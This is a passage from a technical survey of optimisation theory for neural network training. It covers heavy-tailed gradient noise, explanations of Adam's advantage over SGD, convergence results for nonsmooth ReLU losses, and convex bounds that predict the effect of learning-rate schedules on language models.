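They consider the results consistent with p ≈ 1.5, since most of the improvement came before r = 3. But perplexity kept falling slightly until r = 8, which would suggest a p of about 1.14. The curvature of the loss also differs between norms and could produce the same pattern, so the results are weak evidence about the noise.

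### How normal noise can produce a tail index of 1.2

The estimator that Zhang and Lin used adds up the pooled values in groups of K₁ and compares the sums with single values:

1/α̂ = (average ln|sum| − average ln|single value|) / ln K₁.

A sum of K₁ independent normal values of equal scale is typically √K₁ times as large as a single value, so α̂ = 2. Heavier tails make the sums larger and the estimate lower.

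Unequal scales have the same effect. Suppose every coordinate is normally distributed, but some have larger standard deviations than others. If each group contains a representative mix, the estimator gives

1/α̂ = ½ + ln(s_rms/s_geo) / ln K₁,

where s_rms is the root mean square of the standard deviations and s_geo is their geometric mean. The root mean square is always larger unless all the standard deviations are equal, so the estimate falls below 2 even though every coordinate has a finite variance.

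In nanochat, each matrix with an index near 1.2 has 2.36 million entries, so 32 batches give 75.5 million values, in groups of about 8,200. Normal noise would produce an estimate of 1.2 if s_rms were about 20 times s_geo. That ratio is plausible for these matrices because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the output of the hidden unit that feeds it, and nanochat squares these outputs, which exaggerates the differences between units. Correlation between neighbouring entries can also lower the estimate. In the extreme case where all K₁ values in a group are identical, their sum is K₁ times as large as each value, which gives α̂ = 1.

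Zhang and Lin call their figures descriptive estimates for pooled coordinates. Their theorem concerns how the norm of the whole noise matrix varies between batches. If the entries were independent and normal with unequal scales, this norm would hardly vary. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found concentrated noise for the kind of image model on which Simsekli and colleagues had found heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the noise vector, while Simsekli and colleagues treated each coordinate as a separate number. A direct test of the theorem's assumption would need many more than 32 batches, because so few would probably miss an event that happens once in a thousand batches.

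In 2019, Panigrahi, Somani and colleagues found that a normal distribution described gradient noise best for batches of 256 or more, at least early in training. The central limit theorem predicts this if the variance is finite. If the noise had a tail index of 1.5, averages would keep their heavy tails, and a batch 1,000 times larger would reduce the noise only 10-fold, compared with about 32-fold under finite variance. Measuring how fast the noise shrinks as batches grow would therefore be a better test of whether the variance is finite than looking at one batch size.

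### Can the variance be infinite on a finite dataset?

A finite dataset has finitely many batches. If each batch has a finite gradient, the variance of the stochastic gradient at any fixed parameter value is finite, so strictly speaking the tail index is never below 2. Zhang and colleagues accept that the true variance may be finite, but argue that it may be too large to give a useful bound.

Whether the variance is too large depends on the accuracy required. Suppose a billion examples have the noise in the first table. The largest values are about a million, and the variance is about 14,300. Ignoring constants, and with L and Δ equal to 1, the bound that assumes finite variance is 14,300/ε⁴ steps. The heavy-tailed bound with p = 4/3 is about 19,500/ε⁶, which is more steps for every ε below about 1.2. Assuming infinite variance is therefore not always more useful, even when the noise closely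 follows a heavy-tailed distribution.

The heavy-tail assumption makes more sense for training on a stream of new text, where most examples appear only once. The variance then grows as more data is collected, but the p-th moment stays bounded. Heavy tails here describe the source of the data, not the loss on one fixed dataset.

### Does removing the noise remove Adam's advantage?

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that heavy-tailed gradients explain why Adam beats SGD, also reported the first evidence against that explanation. They found that clipped SGD, which has the best possible convergence rate under heavy tails, trained BERT faster than plain SGD but remained far behind Adam, even after extensive tuning.

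They therefore clipped each coordinate separately, with a threshold based on the size of that coordinate's recent gradients. This method reached a lower validation loss than Adam, with 1.615 against 1.718 for a 12-layer BERT and 1.413 against 1.432 for a 24-layer one. Its success shows that treating coordinates separately matters, but that could be because their gradients and curvatures have different scales, whether or not the noise is heavy-tailed.

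A low tail index does not guarantee that Adam has an advantage either. Zhang and Lin's CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.37% test accuracy with both AdamW and momentum SGD, although its estimated tail indices were as low as those of nanochat's most heavy-tailed matrices. Every run used clipping, so the result is compatible with the theory for clipped SGD.

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in 2023. If Adam wins because it handles noise better, its lead should shrink as batches grow and disappear when each batch is the whole dataset. They trained image and language models with increasing batch sizes, up to the full dataset, and Adam kept its lead on the language tasks. Reducing the noise helped Adam more than SGD, and with large batches Adam behaved much like sign descent with momentum.

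This is strong evidence that noise of any kind is not the main cause of the gap in those models. Heavy tails cannot explain a difference between two methods that both use exact gradients. Noise may still matter in other cases, and full-batch training is practical only on small datasets.

### Rare words

In 2024, Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, based on how often words occur. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, nearly a quarter of the text then consists of words at least 1,000 times rarer than the most common one.

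A simplified loss shows why this slows gradient descent. Give each word its own parameter xₖ and let

f(x) = ½ Σₖ πₖ(xₖ − 1)²,

where πₖ is the word's frequency. The largest curvature is π₁, so take η = 1/π₁. Each step multiplies the error for word k by 1 − 1/k. The most common word is learned in one step, but halving the error for the thousandth takes about 690 steps. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 brings every parameter from 0 to 1 in 100 steps. The gradients are exact, so only the word frequencies are heavy-tailed.

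Kunstner, Milligan and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. With gradient descent, the loss on rare words fell much more slowly than the loss on common ones, while Adam's progress depended far less on word frequency. They reproduced the effect in linear models, and in image classifiers by making some classes very rare.

Rare words could also make gradient noise look heavy-tailed. Parameters tied to a rare word receive little gradient from most batches and much more from the few that contain it. Rare words could then cause both the noise and Adam's advantage, so finding the two together in BERT does not show that one produces the other.

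Two theoretical papers from 2025 support this account. Yadav, Xie and colleagues proved that sign descent converges faster than normalised gradient descent in a minimal model of next-word prediction with unequal word frequencies. Kunstner and Bach studied a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. When the kth most common word has frequency proportional to 1/k, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size, while the number sign descent needs grows only with its square root.

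Class imbalance is probably not the whole explanation. In 2024, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues reproduced both heavy-tailed noise and Adam's advantage in small linear transformers trained on regression problems, which have no words or classes. That year, Zhang, Chen and colleagues pointed to differences in curvature between parts of a transformer, which make it hard to find one step size that works for all of them.

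Batch size also affects Adam's advantage over SGD in the opposite way to what the noise explanation predicts. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto reported in 2025 that well-tuned SGD with momentum can perform about as well as Adam on language models when batches are small, which is when gradients are noisiest. They also found this hard to reconcile with explanations based on class imbalance or curvature alone, since batch size changes neither the word frequencies nor the architecture.

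## What can be proved when the gradient jumps, and does it match training?

The slope of a ReLU unit, max(0, u), jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0, so the gradient of a ReLU network's loss can jump too. Several theorems allow such jumps, but they guarantee less than the smooth theory or require bounded gradients. One of them, a bound for convex losses, predicts how a language model's loss responds to the step size schedule, even though that loss is not convex.

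### A single ReLU unit

Take one unit with weight w, input 1 and target 1, and half the squared error:

f(w) = ½(max(0, w) − 1)².

For negative w the gradient is 0. For positive w it is w − 1, which is close to −1 just above zero. Between −h and h the gradient therefore changes by 1 − h over a distance of 2h. The ratio of change to distance is about 500 for h = 0.001 and 500,000 for h = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as h shrinks, so no finite L works on any interval around zero. Networks with smooth activations do have a finite L on every bounded set.

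*Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* proves this for a unit with a bias and for every nonzero input and target. It also shows that replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation does not remove the problem. The softplus function ln(1 + e^(βu))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but using it in the example above gives a curvature of about −β/4 at w = 0, which is −25 for β = 100 and −250 for β = 1,000.

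In *GD doesn't make the cut*, Kumar (2024) objects to papers that prove convergence for L-smooth losses but run their experiments on ReLU networks. In convex theory, getting within ε of the minimum loss takes on the order of 1/ε steps if the loss is L-smooth, and 1/ε² if it is nonsmooth with bounded gradients. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 steps versus 10,000, ignoring constants.

Kumar also trained VGG-11 and VGG-19 image classifiers with different activations. Without batch normalisation, the smooth activation GELU converged faster than ReLU, especially in the deeper network. With batch normalisation, the difference disappeared. ReLU was slower than softplus with β = 100 but faster than softplus with β = 1,000, even though ReLU is the only one of these activations without a finite L. Worst-case curvature therefore predicts training speed poorly, even if smoothness helps in some networks.

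### Crossing a kink without landing on it

A training step that crosses a kink can violate the Lipschitz condition, because the condition compares the gradients at two points. The common reply that training almost never lands on a kink, since kinks take up no volume in the parameter space, is true but does not rule this out.

Suppose the unit has two equally likely examples with inputs 1 and −1, both with target −1. The average loss is

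f(w) = ¼(|w| + 1)² + ¼,

which has its minimum at w = 0. The curvature is ½ on either side, but the slope jumps from −½ to ½ at the minimum. With η = 0.1, gradient descent from w = 0.01 moves to about −0.04, and the loss rises from 0.505 to 0.521. For L = ½ the descent lemma would guarantee a decrease. The run then approaches a cycle between about 0.026 and −0.026, where the gradient has size 0.51 at every step. It never lands on the kink and never finds a small gradient.

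In this cycle, the change in the gradient divided by the distance moved is 20, or 2/η, so halving the step size doubles the ratio. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues also found a sharpness of 2/η at the edge of stability. We therefore cannot distinguish a kink from high curvature by measuring gradient changes between iterates alone.

A kink can break the descent lemma only if the slope jumps up as w increases, because a downward jump can't make the loss rise faster than the lemma allows. In the example with target 1, the slope jumps down, so the loss bends below its tangent line. The lemma holds there with L = 1, even for steps that cross the kink.

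Averaging over many examples also makes each kink smaller. If a loss has a kink every 0.002 units and the slope rises by 0.002 at each one, over much longer distances the loss behaves as if it had curvature 1. This may be one reason Tran and colleagues measured finite smoothness ratios in ResNet-18, which uses ReLU. Many current language models avoid ReLU's kinks by using GELU, as Kumar notes, though their losses still have no global L.

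### Convergence without a rate

*Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018) gives a convergence guarantee that covers ReLU networks. Its main theorem concerns semialgebraic functions, which can be described with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The squared error of a ReLU network is semialgebraic. The wider class of tame functions also allows exponentials and logarithms, so it includes cross-entropy.

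The loss must also be locally Lipschitz, meaning that its slopes are bounded near each point. The iterates must stay bounded, and the step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. Every limit point of SGD is then stationary with probability one. The proof compares the iterates with a continuous path that moves against the gradient, and shows that the loss falls along this path until the path reaches a stationary point. Tame functions consist of well-behaved smooth pieces, which rules out the endless oscillations that could make this argument fail.

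"Stationary" has a weaker meaning here. A point is stationary if gradients from arbitrarily close to it have a weighted average of zero. The minimum of the two-example loss is stationary because the nearby gradients, −½ and ½, average to zero. The peak of −|w| is also stationary by this definition.

Kumar objects that practitioners often divide the step size by a constant factor at regular intervals, which makes the sum of the step sizes finite. For example, with 1,000 steps at 0.1, then 1,000 at 0.01 and so on, the step sizes total at most about 111. More broadly, the theorem gives no convergence rate, so it guarantees nothing about a run of any given length.

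### Weak convexity

A convergence rate can be proved if the loss is ρ-weakly convex, meaning that adding (ρ/2)‖x‖² makes it convex. Its slope can then jump upward by any amount but cannot jump downward.

The theory replaces the loss with its Moreau envelope,

f_λ(x) = min_y f(y) + ‖y − x‖²/(2λ),

which is smooth for λ < 1/ρ. A small gradient of the envelope at x means that x is close to a nearly stationary point of f. In the two-example loss, the ordinary gradient at w = 0.026 is 0.51, while the envelope's gradient with λ = 1 is 0.026. SGD needs order 1/ε⁴ steps to bring the envelope's gradient below ε, the same rate as for L-smooth losses.

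The condition holds for problems such as fitting a smooth model with absolute error, at least on a bounded set. It fails for the single ReLU unit with target 1, because adding a quadratic cannot cancel a downward jump in the gradient. Smooth activations do not guarantee the condition over the whole space either. For the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)², the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −(t² + 1) at (t, −t), so no single ρ is large enough for all t.

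### Averaging gradients over a small ball

Without weak convexity, a method may be unable even to get near a point with a small gradient in any reasonable time. Goldstein stationarity asks for less. A point x is (δ, ε)-stationary if there is a random point y, never farther than δ from x and equal to x on average, for which

‖E∇f(y)‖ ≤ ε.

The individual gradients can be large if they cancel. In the two-example loss, the points 0.026 and −0.026 have gradients 0.51 and −0.51. Their midpoint is therefore (0.026, 0)-stationary, although neither point has a small gradient. If the loss is L-smooth, the gradient at x has norm at most ε + Lδ, so the condition reduces to the usual one when δ is small.

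Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, prove the best possible rate for finding such points. Like the descent lemma, their argument starts from the fact that the change in loss over a step sₜ is the average of ∇f·sₜ along the path. They compute the stochastic gradient gₜ at a uniformly random point on the path, so the average of gₜ·sₜ equals the expected change in loss. They therefore don't need to assume smoothness, which the descent lemma uses to limit how much the gradient varies along the path.

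However, the method must choose sₜ before gₜ is known. This is an online learning problem, like the one in Adam's original theorem, with gₜ·sₜ as the loss at step t. Online gradient descent solves it by updating sₜ to sₜ − ηgₜ and shortening the result to length D if it is longer. The update resembles SGD with momentum and clipping. If E‖gₜ‖² ≤ G², then over a block of M steps the total loss is at most DG√M worse than that of the best fixed step of length D.

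That best step points against the average gradient of the block. If the average gradient is large, the loss must therefore fall substantially, but it cannot fall by more than the initial gap Δ over the whole run. For N steps in total, this gives

average over blocks of ‖average gradient‖ ≤ Δ/(DN) + (G + σ)/√M,

in expectation. Setting D = δ/M keeps all points in a block within δ of their mean, as Goldstein stationarity requires. With M of order G²/ε², the number of gradients is of order

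G²Δ/(δε³).

When G = Δ = 1 and δ = ε = 0.1, a total of 320,000 gradients in blocks of 1,600 steps is enough, and no step is longer than about 0.00006. For an L-smooth loss, choosing δ = ε/L recovers SGD's 1/ε⁴ rate.

Two papers from October 2026 extend this approach. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* confines the parameters to a convex set, and *Composite Online-to-Nonconvex Conversion with Optimal Oracle Complexity* treats composite losses, which have a separate term such as a penalty.

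### Multiplying each step by a random number

Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Random Scaling and Momentum for Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization*, removed the need to compute gradients between iterates. They multiply each step by a random number r from the exponential distribution with mean 1, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + rsₜ. Then

E[f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ)] = E[∇f(xₜ₊₁)·sₜ].

The equation holds because r has the exponential density e⁻ʳ. With φ(r) = f(xₜ + rsₜ), integration by parts turns the average change ∫₀^∞ e⁻ʳ(φ(r) − φ(0)) dr into ∫₀^∞ e⁻ʳφ′(r) dr, which is the average inner product on the right. The gradient at the new iterate therefore gives the expected change in f with no error term for curvature.

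When online gradient descent chooses the steps, the method is SGD with momentum, except for the random factor. Zhang and Cutkosky relax Goldstein's condition by requiring only that the mean squared distance from x be small. The optimal rate is again of order 1/(δε³) when the root-mean-square distance is of order δ.

Random scaling changes the optimiser. On 50x², plain gradient descent is stable up to η = 0.02, but with random scaling the mean square of x grows once η exceeds 0.01, because occasional long steps overshoot. Zhang and Cutkosky trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each method, and the settings tuned for ordinary momentum still worked well with random scaling. They report a best test accuracy of 94.4% with random scaling and 94.6% without it.

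Tran and colleagues tested the identity by training GPT-2 on the Pile using either AdamW or SGD with momentum. With random scaling, the running sum of ∇f(xₜ₊₁)·sₜ, estimated on the next batch, fell throughout and closely followed the sum of the measured changes in loss. The ordinary update correlation, which multiplies the gradient by the full step rsₜ, had a positive sum with and without random scaling.

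The two sums can have opposite signs because the ordinary correlation gives more weight to long steps, which are more likely to end where the loss slopes upwards. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H, the ordinary correlation exceeds the expected change in loss by sₜ·Hsₜ. For the loss 50x² with η = 0.006, starting from x = 1, the expected change is −24 and the ordinary correlation is +12.

The agreement on GPT-2 shows that noisy batches can estimate progress accurately in a real model. It is not evidence for the convergence rate, because the identity follows from calculus and holds whether the optimiser is good or bad.

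The rate also depends on bounded gradients, and it contains the square of the bound G. Cutkosky and colleagues bound the second moment of every stochastic gradient they use, while Zhang and Cutkosky assume that the full gradient is bounded everywhere and that the variance is bounded. Networks with two or more trainable layers generally violate these bounds somewhere in the parameter space. Kovalev uses a weaker gradient condition, but his results require convexity or quasar-convexity.

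### A convex bound that predicts loss curves

The older theory of convex, nonsmooth losses also combines bounded gradients with no smoothness. Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared one of its bounds with language model training. The bound covers SGD with any sequence of positive step sizes ηₜ. It assumes that the loss on each batch is convex and that E‖gₜ‖² ≤ Gₜ². For a start at distance R from a reference point x⋆,

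E f(x_T) − f(x⋆) ≤ (R² + Σₜ ηₜ²Gₜ²)/(2Σₜ ηₜ) + ½ Σₖ (ηₖ/Σₜ₍ₜ>ₖ₎ ηₜ) · (Σₜ₍ₜ≥ₖ₎ ηₜ²Gₜ²/Σₜ₍ₜ≥ₖ₎ ηₜ),

where k runs from 1 to T − 1. The first fraction is the usual bound for the average iterate. The remaining sum is the extra cost of using the final parameters, and a good schedule keeps it small.

The table gives the bound for R = G = 1 and 10,000 steps, with the best peak step size for each schedule. The constant row uses formulas from Schaipp and colleagues, and the other rows use formulas from *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026). Cooldown means a linear decrease in the step size to zero at the end of the run.

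| Schedule | Best peak step size | Bound on the final loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0030 | 0.0328 |
| Constant, then cooldown over the last 20% | 0.0051 | 0.0216 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 0.0097 | 0.0206 |
| Linear decay to zero | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

In the second row, the bound is still about 0.039 after 8,000 steps, then drops to 0.022 during the cooldown. The validation loss of a 210-million-parameter Llama-style model trained with AdamW showed the same sudden drop. As the bound predicts, the best step size for cosine decay was about twice that for the schedule with a cooldown. The bound also predicts that the best step size shrinks like 1/√T, which agrees with previous experiments.

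Schaipp and colleagues then used the bound to choose a step size for a 124-million-parameter model. They knew the best step size for a schedule with a 20% cooldown, and the bound implied that the best one for linear decay would be about twice as large. That step size matched the best one in their experiments, and linear decay reached a validation loss of 2.9535, compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

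They also extended 50,000-step runs of the 124- and 210-million-parameter models to 100,000 and 200,000 steps. According to the bound, the step size after 40,000 steps should be cut to 52.5% of its value for the 100,000-step runs and to 37.5% for the 200,000-step runs. These cuts lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the step size unchanged. Without them, reaching the same loss would have taken roughly 6,000 more steps (6%) in the 100,000-step runs and 14,500 more (7.25%) in the 200,000-step runs.

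### Which parts of the bound do the predicting

Most of these predictions do not require knowing R or G. If Gₜ is constant, changing R or G multiplies the best step size of every schedule by the same factor, so the ratio between two schedules' best step sizes depends only on their shapes. Tuning the step size for one schedule is then enough to predict the best step size for the others.

To match training, the bound must also apply to the last iterate, since a standard bound on the best iterate does not resemble the measured curves. The gradient norms must also stay away from zero. When Schaipp and colleagues let Gₜ shrink like 1/√t or 1/t, the sudden drop was no longer clearly visible. Either kinks in the loss or batch noise can keep gradient norms away from zero, so this requirement does not show that the loss is nonsmooth.

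A theory with a smooth loss makes similar predictions. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) starts from a linear model with fixed features and squared error, whose loss is quadratic. With its constants fitted to one stepwise schedule, the theory accurately predicted the loss under cosine decay and under a constant schedule with a cooldown, for Llama models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters. Predicting these losses therefore does not require assuming a nonsmooth loss. In both theories, larger steps make faster progress but leave more noise, and lowering the step size at the end removes much of that noise.

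The theories predict different best schedules. Under the convex bound, linear decay is best when the peak step size is fully tuned. Under the kernel model, fitted to a 1-billion-parameter language model, the best schedule is a long stable phase followed by a decay to well below a tenth of the peak step size.

### Follow-ups and failures in 2026

Bu and colleagues replaced f(x⋆), R and G in the bound with three constants fitted to the first half of a training run, then used the resulting formula to predict the loss in the second half. With several optimisers and schedules, the predictions explained at least 95% of the variation in the loss for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and GPT-2 on OpenWebText.

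If the peak step size shrinks like 1/√T, the formula for the loss at the end of a run simplifies to a constant plus a multiple of 1/√T. Bu and colleagues report that this formula extrapolated to GPT-2 runs about 80 times longer and to a model 70 times larger. It also fitted published losses of Chinchilla language models with up to 12.56 billion parameters to within 1%. Some of those fits are weak tests because, for the largest model, two constants were fitted to losses at only three training lengths.

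The formula cannot explain why AdamW beats SGD, because it fits both when its constants are allowed to differ. It also failed to predict test loss when overfitting was severe. The formula has no stability limit either. In the convex bound, a larger step size only raises the noise term proportionally, but in a real run it can cause divergence.

With a constant G, the bound gives no reason for warm-up either. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues, 2026) searched thousands of schedule shapes for a small image classifier and hundreds for an 8-million-parameter language model. The best shapes had both warm-up and gradual decay, and the common schedule families were not optimal. Weight decay, which does not appear in the bound, strongly affected the best shape.

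Changes in gradient norms can explain part of the gap. For a fixed sequence of gradient norms, the convex bound on the average iterate is smallest when ηₜ is proportional to 1/‖gₜ‖², so larger gradients call for smaller steps. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) applied a version of this rule for AdamW to a method that averages past parameters instead of decaying the step size. With several other changes, a 500-million-parameter model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter reached the same loss in 31% less time than with standard schedules. Short runs showed no gain in final loss.

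Defazio points out that normalisation layers give another reason for the same correction. In scale-invariant layers, smaller weights produce larger gradients, and a given step then changes the network's function more. Training therefore depends on an effective step size that varies with the weight norm. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varied the step size and weight norm together so that the effective step size followed the same schedule in each run. The loss curves nearly coincided, including in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A bound that uses only the nominal step size would predict different curves for these runs.

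### Good predictions without convexity

The formula works on ResNet-18 and GPT-2, although its proof assumes convexity, which neither model appears to satisfy. Tran and colleagues found a convexity ratio too low for the convex argument in ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a negative ratio in GPT-2, though they used a different text dataset for GPT-2 than Bu and colleagues did. Without convexity, the proof no longer guarantees the formula, but the formula can still describe how the loss responds to step sizes. Bu and colleagues accept that their fitted constants no longer represent a distance or a gradient bound, and they do not know why the loss behaves as if it were convex.

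According to Bu and colleagues, the proof works if the convexity inequality holds between each iterate and x⋆ and between pairs of iterates, even if the loss is not convex everywhere. Tran and colleagues tested the first condition using only the endpoint of an earlier run as x⋆. The theorem allows any reference point, so using the run's own final parameters might give a higher ratio. Measuring both conditions in the runs whose loss curves the formula predicts would show whether the convex argument applies to those runs or the formula merely fits their curves.
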